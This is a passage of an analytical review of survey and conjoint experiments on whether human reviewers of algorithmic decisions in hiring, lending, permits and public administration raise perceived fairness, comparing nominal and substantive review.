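Wang and colleagues asked job seekers to choose between hiring systems and to rate how acceptable each one was on a five-point scale. The features ranked in much the same order in both, so the order did not depend on forcing people to choose. But job seekers rated each system with its rival on the same screen, which still encouraged them to compare the two. Testing whether people discount a weak reviewer would require showing each arrangement to a separate group.

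The result would also depend on what people assume when a description does not mention a reviewer. Rotterdam School of Management describes a study in which customers who were not told who had made a decision assumed a human had. Telling such customers that an algorithm decided while a human watched would reduce the human role they had imagined, even if the company saw it as adding a human. The same research led to a warning that passive human oversight will not necessarily improve customers' responses, and customers still reacted less positively to an algorithm's favourable decisions. That fits a presence premium near zero, though customers' reactions to a company are not the same as perceived legitimacy.

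Studies of people who use algorithms themselves suggest, by contrast, that a little control produces most of the increase in their willingness to use them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to forecast students' test scores and offered them an imperfect statistical model. People were far more willing to use the model if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the permitted adjustment was too small to improve the forecasts much.

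Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) repeated the test of control over the result and also tested control over the process. Letting people choose the algorithm that trained the model made them less averse to using it, but letting them change the factors it used did not. Giving people control over both the process and the result reduced aversion no more than giving them either one alone.

These people were adjusting a tool for their own use, whereas a patient or jobseeker depends on someone else to use the power to change a decision. If the pattern still carried over, people would discount a reviewer with no power but value one with a little power almost as much as one with a lot.

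## The view that results and reasons matter more than the reviewer

People may care more about what they got and why than about the reviewer, though both views so far assume that they pay the reviewer close attention. Nick van Terheyden wanted Cigna to pay for his blood test or give him a good reason for refusing. On this view, he would have thought little better of the refusal if a doctor had spent ten minutes on his file before sending the same letter.

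On this view, adding a human to an automated system is a bigger change than giving an existing reviewer more power. If people's ratings don't change when a description adds a human, they should hardly change when it adds detail about how much that human does. An agency would then gain more from making fewer mistakes and writing better letters than from strengthening its reviewers.

Waldman and Martin found a large penalty for mistakes, and Horvath and colleagues found effects of accuracy and cost in a conjoint experiment. But Waldman and Martin's study of public decisions also found that an overseer raised ratings, so the argument depends on studies in which adding a human had no detectable effect.

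### Passing or failing a test

Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied 579 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers read that the site was trying out an algorithm to decide who earned its "Masters" qualification, which gives access to exclusive and often better-paid tasks. Each worker then entered an ID and learned whether they had passed. The researchers had picked the results at random, and told the workers so at the end.

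The description of the system varied too. Some workers read that the algorithm made the final decision, and others read that staff would then consider its decision "on a case-by-case basis". Workers had to answer quiz questions about the description correctly before continuing. They then answered six questions about the fairness of the process on a seven-point scale. The table shows how four of the changes affected the average rating.

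| What changed | Effect on perceived fairness |
|---|---|
| The worker failed instead of passing | −1.04 |
| The algorithm's error rates differed widely by gender, age and race | −0.40 |
| The organisation published details of the algorithm | −0.15 |
| Staff considered each decision | 0.09 |

Only the first two effects were distinguishable from zero. The estimate for staff review has a margin of error of about 0.22 points, so the true effect could be a small loss or a gain of up to about 0.3 points. Even that gain would be less than a third of the difference between passing and failing.

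The effect of passing supports this view less than it seems to. Many of these workers may have given higher ratings because they liked passing, not because they saw the process as more legitimate. Skilled workers who failed had a better reason for their low ratings, since the result was some evidence that the algorithm was inaccurate, and one of the six questions was about whether the process would make mistakes. But failing also lowered ratings among workers who had expected to fail, and they had less reason to blame the algorithm.

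The null result for staff review is also open to doubt. Wang and colleagues suspect that workers did not believe the description, or did not know what difference the review would make. Workers saw their outcome in the same session, with a message that the algorithm had processed their history, which was too soon for a member of staff to have plausibly considered the case. Anyone who noticed this would have concluded that the promised review was nominal or had not yet happened.

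Workers also disagreed about whether human involvement makes the process fairer. One wanted "some human oversight to increase its fairness", while another thought the process somewhat fair "because there is no human error from an Amazon employee". If equal numbers felt equally strongly each way, the average effect would be zero even though every worker cared about human involvement.

Staff review also seemed to do more for workers who passed than for those who failed, though the 0.42-point difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. If workers had valued the staff as a safeguard against wrongful failure, review should have done more for those who failed. Perhaps a failure feels more final when a human is supposed to have checked it.

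### A refused loan

The 267 participants in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) had no personal stake in the decision. Each read one of 24 versions of a story about Kim, a fictional customer whose bank had refused an online loan application. The versions varied whether Kim got an explanation, whether a human oversaw the system, whether and how Kim could contest the refusal, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday.

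In the versions without oversight, the process was fully automated. In the others, the bank combined artificial intelligence with "human expertise". The AI system evaluated every application. If its confidence in the verdict was high, the applicant got an email. If its confidence was low, a human gave the final verdict.

Oversight made no detectable difference to perceived procedural fairness. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect as if it had one. This makes the null result more informative than most, which may only mean that a study was too small. But the researchers chose their sample size to detect a difference of about half a standard deviation, so a smaller benefit is possible.

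Explanations and appeals did better. The explanation strongly raised informational fairness. It listed how much each piece of information had counted and what would have changed the verdict, such as asking for a loan 5% smaller. The chance to contest the refusal raised procedural fairness. A one-point rise in procedural fairness went with a 0.87-point rise in overall fairness, compared with 0.27 points for informational fairness, so the chance to object may have helped the bank more than the explanation did.

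Participants rated two kinds of appeal about equally. In one, Kim could object and send more information, and the same AI system would look again. In the other, a human would make a completely new decision from the information the bank already had. This result fits the view that the reviewer hardly matters, but participants may instead have valued a human reviewer and the chance to add information about equally, since each appeal offered only one of them. The human appeal scored higher on one of the seven questions about procedure, the one about ethical standards.

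Much of the benefit of an appeal came from a question about whether the process allowed corrections, and participants could answer that from the description alone. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average for having a voice in the process rose from −1.84 with no appeal to −0.81 when a machine handled the appeal and −0.65 when a human did. The average for influence over the outcome stayed below −1 with or without an appeal. Participants gave the bank credit for an appeal they did not expect to help Kim much, which is closer to what the presence view predicts.

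According to Yurrita and colleagues, however, Kristen Vaccaro and her co-authors found in 2020 that none of the appeal designs they tested made an algorithmic decision seem fairer than it did with no appeal. The study's title, *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, suggests one explanation, which is that people who expect a company to ignore appeals have little reason to care whether or how they can appeal.

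The loan study also found some evidence that people did care about human involvement. In open comments, 75 of the 267 participants asked for more of it, whether or not their version included oversight. Thirteen people wanted a human to make the final decision in every case. Others valued the speed of automation or thought it removed human prejudice, so opinions were divided, as they were on Mechanical Turk.

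The description gave participants reason to ask for more. A human saw only the cases in which the system had low confidence, and participants did not learn whether Kim's was one of them. Someone who assumed that the system's confidence was high would have concluded that no human looked at the application, and that the "hybrid" process therefore treated Kim exactly as the automated one did.

### Reasons without a human

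The evidence on reasons is stronger for public decisions. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed official letters to 4,250 people in Germany, selected with quotas to match the population's age, gender and education. Each person read about an asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place, and a graduate who had applied for a master's course. The letters either had a human signature or had no signature and opened with a statement that the decision was entirely automated.

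The letters also gave different reasons, or none. The table describes the reasons with examples from the daycare letter. Each gain is the average increase on a seven-point fairness scale, across all three situations, compared with a letter that gave no reason.

| Reason in the letter | Gain with a human signature | Gain when automated |
|---|---|---|
| The allocation followed the applicable regulations | 0.39 | 0.30 |
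| The general rule for allocating places | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| The rule, and what the mother could have done to get an offer | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| The rule, and why there was no place for her child | 0.82 | 1.22 |

When the letters gave no reason, people rated the signed one 0.58 points fairer than the automated one. Adding a reason specific to the case raised the automated letter's rating more than the signed one's, which cut the difference to about 0.2 points. By the same estimates, an automated letter that explained why the applicant had lost scored about 0.6 points higher than a signed letter with no explanation. On this evidence, an agency that could make only one change would do better to explain its decisions than to have officials sign them.

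When the letters gave a specific reason, the difference between signed and automated letters shrank more in some situations than in others. It fell to 0.08 points or less for the master's course. For the asylum seeker, it was around 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero but no smaller than the average across the three situations. For the daycare place, it was still between 0.26 and 0.36 points, clearly above zero.

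These letters attributed each decision to either a human or a program, and none described a reviewer. The results show that reasons can make up for the absence of a human, but this doesn't quite show that a reviewer's power is unimportant. People who read a signed letter could also imagine for themselves how carefully the official had considered the case.

Even the least informative reason, a statement that the authorities had followed the regulations, raised ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points. Authorities have to follow the regulations anyway, so the mother learned nothing about her child's application from it. An empty reason is similar to nominal review, and people gave it some credit just for having the form of a reason.

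Specific reasons helped much more, but participants could not check whether they were true. Cigna's letter to van Terheyden also gave a reason, which turned out to be wrong. Henning and Langenbach also caution that the decisions in their study depended on fairly clear criteria, such as whether a daycare centre had a free place. It may be harder to satisfy people with reasons when the decision is a matter of judgment, which is when a reviewer can contribute most.

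Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found a similar pattern with judges. In two experiments, Americans read about legal proceedings before a human or an AI judge, such as a consumer's refund claim, a bail decision or a criminal sentencing. They rated the human proceedings as fairer, but a hearing improved the ratings of both kinds of judge. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing or gave a decision that people could understand. Participants saw an AI judge that did both as about as fair as a human judge who did neither.

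Chen and colleagues then found that beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the human judge's advantage than beliefs about whether the person had a voice or the judge understood their position. This suggests that people prefer a human partly because they expect a human to get the answer right. That preference could fade as they see evidence that programs are more accurate.

This analysis was exploratory, and only the part about accuracy supports the view that results matter most. Thoroughness concerns what the decision-maker does, so people who want a thorough decision have good reason to give a lower rating to a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a file.

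### When a human made a large difference

Yurrita and colleagues (2025) found the effect that was missing from the loan study. They asked 223 people about a city that used AI to investigate reports of illegal holiday rentals. In the automated version, the system's evaluation of a reported property determined whether the owner got a warning letter. In the other version, the system only screened the reports, and a civil servant then evaluated its output and used their own judgment to decide whether to send a warning.

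People rated the version with the civil servant 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale. That is slightly more than the gap in ratings between passing and failing in the Mechanical Turk study, although that study averaged six questions and this one used a single question. This result is hard to reconcile with a general claim that human involvement does little for perceived fairness.

Participants also rated the civil servant and the system together as more competent, more benevolent and higher in integrity than the system alone. Competence and integrity accounted for the gain in fairness, but benevolence did not predict fairness once the analysis included the other two. The average benevolence rating was below the midpoint of the scale even with the civil servant. People seem to have valued the civil servant more for doing the job properly than for being kind, which agrees with what Chen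 and colleagues found about judges.

The human had a different role in each of the three studies:

| Decision | What the human did | Effect on perceived fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Masters qualification | Considered the algorithm's decision case by case | 0.09 points, not distinguishable from zero |
| Loan | Decided only the cases in which the system had low confidence | None detected |
| Warning about a holiday rental | Evaluated the system's output and made the decision | 1.25 points |

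Yurrita and colleagues suggest that the human's role explains the results. In the Mechanical Turk and bank studies, a human supervised a system that made the decisions, while in the rental study the system advised a human who made them. If they are right, the null results apply only to weak forms of review, and people care a good deal about what the human does.

The explanation is plausible, but the studies differed in other ways that could have produced the same results. Participants in the rental study saw a diagram of the process and a worked example, so they probably understood the human's part more clearly. Before rating fairness, they also answered 17 questions about the decision-maker's competence, benevolence and integrity, which must have drawn their attention to who was deciding. Yurrita and colleagues name the change of method as another possible reason for the difference.

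Nagtegaal's earlier study of public employees complicates the role explanation. As Yurrita and colleagues describe it, the study also had a human evaluate an algorithm's output, and this could improve perceived procedural fairness for simple tasks. For complex tasks, people preferred the combination of human and algorithm only when they saw the alternatives side by side. The effect of this role therefore depended on the task and on whether people had something to compare it with. Hsee found a similar effect of comparison with the dictionaries.

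### What a null result can mean

Suppose both null results are accurate, so adding a human had no effect on the average rating. In the equation, a reviewer adds p + sk, where p is the effect of the reviewer's presence, s is the effect of power, and k is how much power people think the reviewer has. If participants imagined a powerful reviewer, k was near 1, so p + s must be close to zero. Then, unless the two effects cancel out, neither presence nor power matters much, and the argument from the large change to the small one works.

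If participants imagined a reviewer who approves whatever the system decides, then the reviewer's power, k, was near zero. In that case, the null results show only that the presence premium, p, is close to zero. Sensitivity to power, s, could still be large, because no participant imagined a reviewer with much power.

The tiny effect on Mechanical Turk is compatible with people caring a great deal about a reviewer's power, and it does not take an extreme assumption to show this. Suppose that a reviewer's presence alone adds nothing and full review adds 1.25 points, the figure from the rental study. If workers thought the staff had 7% of a full reviewer's power, the staff would add 0.09 points, which is the effect that Wang, Harper and Zhu measured. This example rests on an invented assumption and treats two different scales as if they were the same.

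Paying for stronger reviewers would add nothing to an agency's legitimacy if people don't care whether reviewers change decisions, but it could add a lot if people already assume that review is nominal, provided they believed the new reviewers had real power. In either case, the agency would lose little by admitting that its current reviewers seldom change anything.

The second reading would also turn the null results into evidence for the rival view that people discount review without power.

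Some details of the two studies, such as the immediate results on Mechanical Turk and the bank's limited use of its human, suggest that participants assumed the review was nominal. But these are only hints, and some participants plainly preferred to have no human involved. Neither study measured how often participants expected the human to change a result, so neither settles the matter. It would have helped to ask participants how many refusals out of a hundred they thought the reviewer would reverse. If adding a reviewer made no difference even to people who answered "thirty", it would be much harder to argue that they had assumed the review was nominal.

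## Does it matter how much of the work the reviewer does?

In two experiments on decisions by public authorities, participants learned how much of the work a human official did, so they didn't have to guess. One experiment described the official's share in words and the other in percentages. In both, people generally thought better of a procedure when the official did more, but the effects were small and varied with the kind of decision.

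### An official who looks always, or only sometimes

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, recruited 1,598 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk and assigned each one to read about one of four procedures. Everyone read about their procedure in three settings, in random order: police deciding whether to search everyone in a small area for weapons, a school admissions board choosing applicants, and an immigration authority choosing where in the country a refugee would live. Each decision rested on a prediction, such as the applicant's chance of graduating or the refugee's chance of finding a job.

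Participants rated how fair the procedure was, from 1 ("very unfair") to 7 ("very fair"), and how accurate they expected the prediction to be. They did not learn how any case turned out, so their ratings couldn't reflect pleasure or disappointment at a result, unlike those of the workers who passed or failed the "Masters" test.

| Procedure | Who analyses the case | Who has the final say | Average fairness | Average expected accuracy |
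|---|---|---|---|---|
| High involvement | The program, and always the official | The official | 5.20 | 5.2 |
| Human alone | The official | The official | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| Low involvement | The program, and sometimes the official | The official | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| Machine alone | The program | The program | 4.64 | 4.83 |

In both mixed procedures, participants read that the official "has discretion in this decision". With high involvement, the official and the program both analyse every case in depth. With low involvement, the official analyses only some cases, and the decision "will usually be based on the computer algorithm alone". The official has the same formal authority in both, so the 0.36-point gap in fairness ratings is a fairly clean estimate of how much fairer people think a procedure is when the official exercises discretion in every case. The gap is only about a quarter of a standard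 deviation. If the ratings followed a bell curve, roughly two in five people who read about low involvement would have rated it above the average for high involvement.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach compared the procedures with Mann–Whitney tests, which check whether one group tends to give higher ratings than another. High involvement received higher ratings than each of the other three procedures (p < 0.001). Machine alone received lower ratings than human alone (p < 0.001) and low involvement (p = 0.031). The difference between human alone and low involvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.168).

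All four procedures had average ratings above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so most people did not consider any of them badly unfair, even the one in which the official could not override the program. With other characteristics held constant, Republicans gave ratings about 0.6 points higher than Democrats did, slightly more than the gap between the highest- and lowest-rated procedures.

### Why a human alone did no better than low involvement

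Adding a program while the official still analysed every case raised the average fairness rating by 0.31 points. Cutting the official's analysis to only some cases then lowered it by 0.36. The two changes nearly cancelled out, leaving averages of 4.89 for a human alone and 4.84 for low human involvement. These averages fit Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's conclusion that it makes little difference to people if the official hands most of the job to a program, but they don't show that the amount of human work is unimportant, because the comparison combines both changes.

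The three decisions also differ in ways the overall averages don't show. The last column gives each decision's retained share, calculated from unrounded estimates using the method explained below.

| Decision | High involvement | Human alone | Low involvement | Machine alone | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police searches | 5.02 | 4.51 | 4.74 | 4.50 | 45% |
| School admissions | 5.29 | 5.15 | 4.86 | 4.70 | 27% |
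| Placing refugees | 5.29 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 4.71 | 38% |

For school admissions, people rated low human involvement as clearly less fair than a board working without a program (p = 0.004). An authority that told rejected applicants their board "sometimes" looked at the file therefore could not rely on the tie between these two procedures in the overall results. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach point out that the human decision-maker was a group in this setting and a single official in the others, which may have made the human procedure look better.

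For police searches, people rated an officer alone no higher than a machine alone. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that Americans had lost trust in the police after repeated abuses, including the murder of George Floyd in 2020. Yet people rated an officer and a machine working together about half a point above either alone. Perhaps they wanted each to check the other, which would be a reason to value human review even if they didn't much trust the human.

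### How much of the gain survives

The study has something close to the three conditions needed for a retained share. Machine alone can stand for no reviewer, low involvement for nominal review and high involvement for full review:

(4.84 − 4.64) / (5.20 − 4.64) = 0.20 / 0.56 ≈ 36%

So about a third of the gain remained when the official usually left the decision to the program. That is closer to the 20% used earlier to illustrate the view that people discount review when the reviewer lacks power than to the 80% used for the view that a human's presence is enough.

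Participants also said how much they would want the procedure used if the decision affected them personally, and how much for the general public. These questions are closer to measuring acceptance than procedural fairness. The same calculation gives 34% for a person's own case and 37% for the public, so the result does not depend on how people understood the word "fair".

The 36% figure is very imprecise because it is one small difference divided by another. The difference between machine alone and either mixed procedure has a standard error of about 0.095 points. A rough calculation from those errors gives a 95% interval for the retained share of about 4% to 65%, which means a nominal reviewer could keep almost none of the credit or most of it. The variation between police, schools and refugees is well within that margin, so it is not good evidence that nominal review works better in some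 fields than in others.

Even low involvement's advantage over the machine alone is uncertain. The p-value of 0.031 comes from a test that treated all 4,794 ratings as if they came from different people, although each participant gave three. Someone who rates generously raises three ratings at once, so the ratings contain less independent information than the same number from different people would. When an appendix averages each person's ratings and counts each person once, the Mann–Whitney p-value rises to 0.195, which is not good evidence of a difference. A t-test on the same averages, which compares the means directly, gives 0.046.

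A regression that allows for repeated ratings by the same person gives p = 0.031 for the difference between low involvement and the machine, or p = 0.017 with controls for the setting and for people's characteristics. The difference is significant in the tests that compare means, though barely in one of them, but not in the test that compares ranks. High involvement is rated higher than every other procedure, with p < 0.001 on both tests when each person counts once.

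Hermstrüwer and Langenbach calculated that a study of this size, with about 400 people per procedure, could reliably detect differences of roughly 0.3 points or more. If low involvement really adds 0.20 points, another study of the same size could easily fail to detect it.

### A machine with an official beside it

Besides sampling error, the 36% has the problem that the condition called "machine alone" includes an official. The senior police officer collects the information on past assaults and runs the program. The admissions board interviews the applicant, and the case manager interviews the refugee. Participants then read that the official "cannot override the decision of the computer algorithm", so this official resembles the clerk who can listen to a driver but cannot register the car.

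If people gave some credit for that powerless official, a procedure without any official would have scored below 4.64, and the true retained share would be higher than 36%. If it had scored 4.44, for example, low involvement would add 0.40 points and high involvement 0.76, for a retained share of 53%. For the share to reach 80%, the powerless official would have to add about 1.24 points. That seems a lot for someone who gathers the papers, since it is more than twice the range between the best and worst of the four procedures.

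Low involvement also includes some real review, which shifts the estimate in the opposite direction. An official who sometimes analyses a case in depth does more than the Cigna doctors did, according to the former employees. The official's power, k, is therefore above zero in the equation, and some of the 0.20 points reflect sensitivity to power rather than the presence premium.

The size of the presence premium depends on what readers took "sometimes" to mean. If they took it to mean one case in ten (k = 0.1), the premium would be 0.16 points and the retained share 29%. At three cases in ten, the premium would be about 0.05 points and the share 8%. At 36 cases in a hundred, the premium would be zero, and readers would be giving the official credit only for the share of cases the official analysed. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities because it never put a number on "sometimes".

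The low-involvement condition also differs from the machine condition in formal authority. The official can override the program in every case and uses independent judgment in some. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach acknowledge that the human could always reverse the program in both mixed procedures, so any shift of power to the program happened in practice, not under the rules. People may have valued the power to override as a safeguard even when it went unused. A condition in which the official had discretion but never looked at a case would have shown how much that safeguard is worth by itself.

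### Do people expect more work to mean fewer mistakes?

If results matter most, people should like high human involvement because two analyses are more likely to get the answer right than one. Participants did expect it to be the most accurate procedure. They expected a human alone and a machine alone to be about equally accurate (p = 0.223), although Hermstrüwer and Langenbach note that statistical models usually outperform humans at prediction.

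Expected accuracy explained much of the advantage that high involvement had over a human alone. In a regression controlling for people's characteristics, that advantage was 0.25 points, and it fell to 0.11 when the regression also included each person's accuracy rating. A mediation analysis, which divides an effect into the part that runs through another variable and the part that does not, gave a similar result. But including accuracy ratings only reduced the machine's disadvantage against a human alone from 0.25 points to 0.21, and the mediation analysis detected no part of it that ran through accuracy. People therefore rated the machine lower for some reason other than expecting it to make more mistakes.

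The gap between high and low involvement is the most relevant to nominal review. Including accuracy reduced it by about 30%, from 0.30 points to 0.21, and the remaining gap was still statistically significant (p < 0.001). So people wanted the official to do the analysis partly because they expected better predictions, but most of the preference had another source. It could be respect for the person concerned, or a wish for someone to answer for the decision.

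This differs from the study of judges by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, where accuracy and thoroughness mattered more than being heard. But the questions were different. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked only about the accuracy of a prediction, and someone could think a program predicts assaults well and still expect it to order an unreasonable search. Participants also rated accuracy straight after fairness, and the experiment did not vary accuracy at random. Some may have called a procedure accurate because they liked it, in which case the 30% is too high.

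### Permits with a stated human share

Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, ran a conjoint experiment in which 2,143 people in the United Kingdom chose between pairs of systems for handling permits. An administrator processed the application in every system, "with 100% of the decision made by the computer algorithm", or with 75%, 50% or 25%. The systems also differed in accuracy, cost, whether applicants could appeal, and other features.

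Each participant compared five pairs of systems for deciding work visas, then five pairs for residents' parking permits. Each saw one of two versions of the parking task, in which the council gave permits either by location, with limited discretion, or by need and caring responsibilities, with wide discretion. The analyses used the choices of 1,958 people for visas, 925 for parking with limited discretion and 996 for parking with wide discretion. The table shows the percentage-point effect of each change on the chance that people chose a system.

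| Change | Visas | Parking, limited discretion | Parking, wide discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human share from 0% to 25% | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Human share from 0% to 50% | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Human share from 0% to 75% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Algorithm's accuracy from 80% to 99% | 18 | 15 | 11 |
| Cost per application from £10 to £100 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| No possibility of appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |

Only one of the nine estimates for the human share, the four-point gain for visas at 75%, was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Three others (visas at 50%, limited discretion at 75% and wide discretion at 25%) were significant only at the 10% level.

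Even the clearest effect was small, implying that people chose a visa system with no human share about 48% of the time and one with a 75% human share about 52% of the time. Raising the algorithm's accuracy by 19 percentage points increased how often people chose a system by 18 points, so the 75% human share had roughly the same effect as four fewer mistakes per hundred decisions. Horvath and colleagues suggest that citizens may judge legitimacy more by whether a system is accurate and cheap than by whether it involves a human. This is good evidence that results matter more than the reviewer, at least when people can see the accuracy and cost beside the human share.

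The human share had even weaker effects on fairness, which participants rated on a seven-point scale. After conversion to a common scale, the largest effect that was significant even at the 10% level was 0.02, for visas at a 75% human share. Better accuracy had an effect of 0.11 in the same task. The human share made no detectable difference to fairness in either parking task. In the visa task, then, the human share mainly affected which system people would accept, and only slightly affected how fair they thought its procedure was.

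If people wanted an administrator to catch the algorithm's errors, they should have cared more about the human share when the algorithm was right only 80% of the time. Horvath and colleagues predicted this but found little sign of it. The job seekers who valued an appeal equally at every error rate behaved similarly. A high human share did seem to reduce people's dislike of expensive systems, but only for parking with limited discretion. People may find a higher price more reasonable when it pays for someone's time, or the result may be chance, since it was one of many combinations the researchers examined.

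The human share mattered more than average to participants who preferred personal contact. Before choosing between systems, participants said whether they would rather use an app or deal with an administrator in person or by phone for a public service. Those who leaned towards personal contact chose visa systems with no human share 47% of the time and systems with a 75% share 54% of the time. Those who leaned towards apps showed no such preference. Participants' knowledge of AI made no detectable difference.

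### When officials have wide discretion

Where the council had a lot of discretion over parking, people preferred a 25% human share to none, but a share of 50% or 75% gained almost nothing. Horvath and colleagues interpret this as a wish to limit human involvement. The University of Exeter's press release, *Human input boosts citizens' acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness*, goes further and describes people as worried about human bias and in favour of AI where officials have too much discretion.

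The idea is plausible, and it agrees with the evidence from China that some people trust a program more than an official who can use personal judgment. But the result itself is weak. With nine estimates and a 10% threshold, about one would pass by chance if the human share had no effect, and this one does not fit the rising pattern in the other two tasks. In the fairness ratings, a 25% share had an effect of 0.00.

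The two parking tasks differed in more than discretion. A permit that depends on caring responsibilities, unlike one that depends on an address, requires someone to look into a family's life. People may have wanted less human involvement because they disliked the thought of a council officer reading about a sick parent, rather than because they feared bias, and their choices don't show which.

### Sensitivity without a presence premium

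Every permit system in the study includes an administrator, even when the algorithm makes 100% of the decision. That version is a very pure case of nominal review, but the study has no version without a human to compare it with. H is therefore always 1 in the equation. We can use the experiment to estimate sensitivity to power, s, but not the presence premium, p, so we can't calculate the retained share.

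The small effects therefore support two of the three views equally well. Changing the human's share of the decision should have little effect if people care little about reviewers, but also if a human's presence is enough, because the administrator who processed the application would already have satisfied them. The results fit worst with the view that people discount review without power. If they did, they should have objected strongly to an administrator with no share in the decision.

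The hiring experiment by Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt can't reliably fill the gap. In that experiment, a human who decided on the AI's suggestion added about 29 points. If going from no human share to a full one adds only about five points, the retained share would be over 80%. But the five points come from extrapolating the visa estimate beyond 75%, and the 29 come from an American hiring experiment that stated plainly that the human decides. A British visa system with no administrator might not have lost as much support as an American hiring system with no recruiter.

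The results of the two designs may also differ because one description is easier to understand. "Human decides" has an obvious meaning. An administrator who processes an application with 75% of the decision made by an algorithm is much harder to picture, and people who could not picture it may have looked at the price instead. Comparing systems side by side normally makes a difference easier to judge, as it did with Hsee's dictionaries, so a confusing description is one of the better explanations for why the human share mattered so little here.

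### How much weight people want a human to have

Other researchers have asked people directly how to divide influence over a decision. In three studies reported in Haesevoets and colleagues' *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* (2024), people in the United Kingdom wanted AI to have considerably less say than politicians, citizens or human experts. They preferred AI to advise rather than decide by itself, but they did not want to exclude it altogether. They also thought it more suitable for decisions with little ideological content.

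They also thought AI contributed less to legitimacy than the humans did. In their view, it contributed more to output legitimacy (from good results) than to input legitimacy (from including people's views) or throughput legitimacy (from a proper process). The same was true of human experts. If that pattern carries over to human review, adding an expert reviewer may reassure people about the result without making them feel any better represented.

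The weights also make it harder to treat human involvement as simply good. Haesevoets, Verschuere and Roets (2025), in *People's preferred balance between politicians, citizens, and experts in policy-making decisions*, found that people want all three groups to have some influence, but in different amounts. So when people give AI a small weight, they are dividing influence among several parties, and the weight depends on who the others are. A citizen might want an elected minister to have more say than the clerk who checks the minister's software.

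*Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* reports a more recent survey in the United Kingdom and Japan, which found the same attitude towards members of parliament. People were open to MPs using AI as a tool but strongly resisted handing decisions over to machines. These answers show that people prefer a human to have a large say. But someone can want one division of influence and still tolerate a very different one, so the answers don't show how much lower people would rate a decision after learning that the human had only a small say in it. In the British permit choices, for example, people readily gave up much of the human share when the alternative was cheaper or more accurate.

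### The age of the evidence

Horvath and colleagues collected their data in December 2019, nearly seven years ago. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach were presenting their study at conferences in 2021, so their data are probably at least five years old. Both experiments described a "computer algorithm", and most participants would not yet have used a chatbot that could write a letter or explain a decision. People today may expect more from the program, which would make a human reviewer seem less necessary. They may also have heard of more failures, which would make a reviewer seem more necessary.

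Neither experiment appears to have a published replication from 2025 or 2026. In the closest newer study, *With AI through the energy crisis?*, Lünich, Roth and Starke asked 1,205 Germans about energy policy and found little difference in legitimacy between decisions by humans and decisions by humans with AI support. This is similar to comparing a human alone with a mixed procedure, but the study did not vary how much the human does.

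*Balancing Automation and Discretion* (Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues, 2026) varied both how humans and AI shared a decision and how much was at stake. Its 43 participants used a self-service kiosk for public services in a "Wizard-of-Oz" study, in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine. Using a kiosk is more realistic than reading a paragraph, but 43 people are far too few to estimate a retained share precisely, since a sample of 1,598 gave an interval from about 4% to 65%.

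### What a share of the work leaves open

Even the exact percentages in the British study have at least two meanings. "75% of the decision" could be a weight within each case. Suppose the program and the administrator each score an application from 0 to 100, with weights of 75% and 25%, and applicants need a weighted average of 50 to pass. If the program gives 70, the applicant passes with 52.5 even when the administrator gives zero. The administrator can change the outcome only when the program's score is fairly close to 50.

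The percentage could instead be a share of cases, so that the program alone decides 75 of every 100 applications and the administrator alone decides the other 25. People who want someone to consider every file might dislike this more than giving the administrator a small weight in each case, while people who want a human for the hard cases might prefer it. The British participants had to interpret the percentage themselves, and if half chose each reading, the average effect mixes two different attitudes.

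On either reading, the human share of the work does not determine the override rate. An administrator who independently decides 25 of every 100 cases and agrees with the program in 24 of them changes one result. If the administrator disagrees in ten of the 25, ten results change, though the share of the work is the same.

Neither Hermstrüwer and Langenbach nor Horvath and colleagues told participants how often the human changed the outcome. In the American descriptions, an official with high involvement analyses every case but could agree with the program every time. An official with low involvement analyses one case in five, and would change 10% of the results by disagreeing in half of those. People rated high involvement as fairer without knowing whether it changed more results.

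## Does it matter whether the reviewer decides or only advises, and has time?

An official can read every file carefully and still have no say in the result. People may care less about how much the official reads than about what happens when the official disagrees with the program, which depends on how the review is set up.

| Arrangement | If the human disagrees | If the human does nothing |
|---|---|---|
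| The system advises and a human decides | The human's view prevails | The case waits |
| The system decides and a human may veto | The human can stop the decision | The system's decision takes effect |
| The system decides and a human only comments | The system's decision takes effect | The system's decision takes effect |

The last column shows why time matters. A rushed official with full authority can end up doing the same as one who never uses a veto. Suppose a careful reading takes 20 minutes and an official receives 100 files in a seven-hour day. The official can read only 21 of them. If the official only has a veto, the other 79 decisions take effect unread, whereas an official who has to decide every case must either leave those 79 waiting or sign them unread.

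Yurrita and colleagues suggest that people value a human who decides much more than one who supervises, but they based this on a comparison of separate studies. A better test would compare the two roles in one study. Most of the experiments below compare a human who decides with a system that acts alone, and only one small experiment distinguishes deciding from supervising. The closest thing to a human who only comments is the official in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's "machine alone" procedure, who gathers the facts but cannot override the program.

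### A budget that politicians pass

In April 2019, Starke and Lünich tested how 572 members of a German volunteer panel judged the way the European Union divides its annual budget. Everyone read a text of about 250 words and saw the same pie chart of the budget. In one version of the text, politicians decided alone, in another an AI system decided alone, and in the third the system suggested decisions that the politicians then passed.

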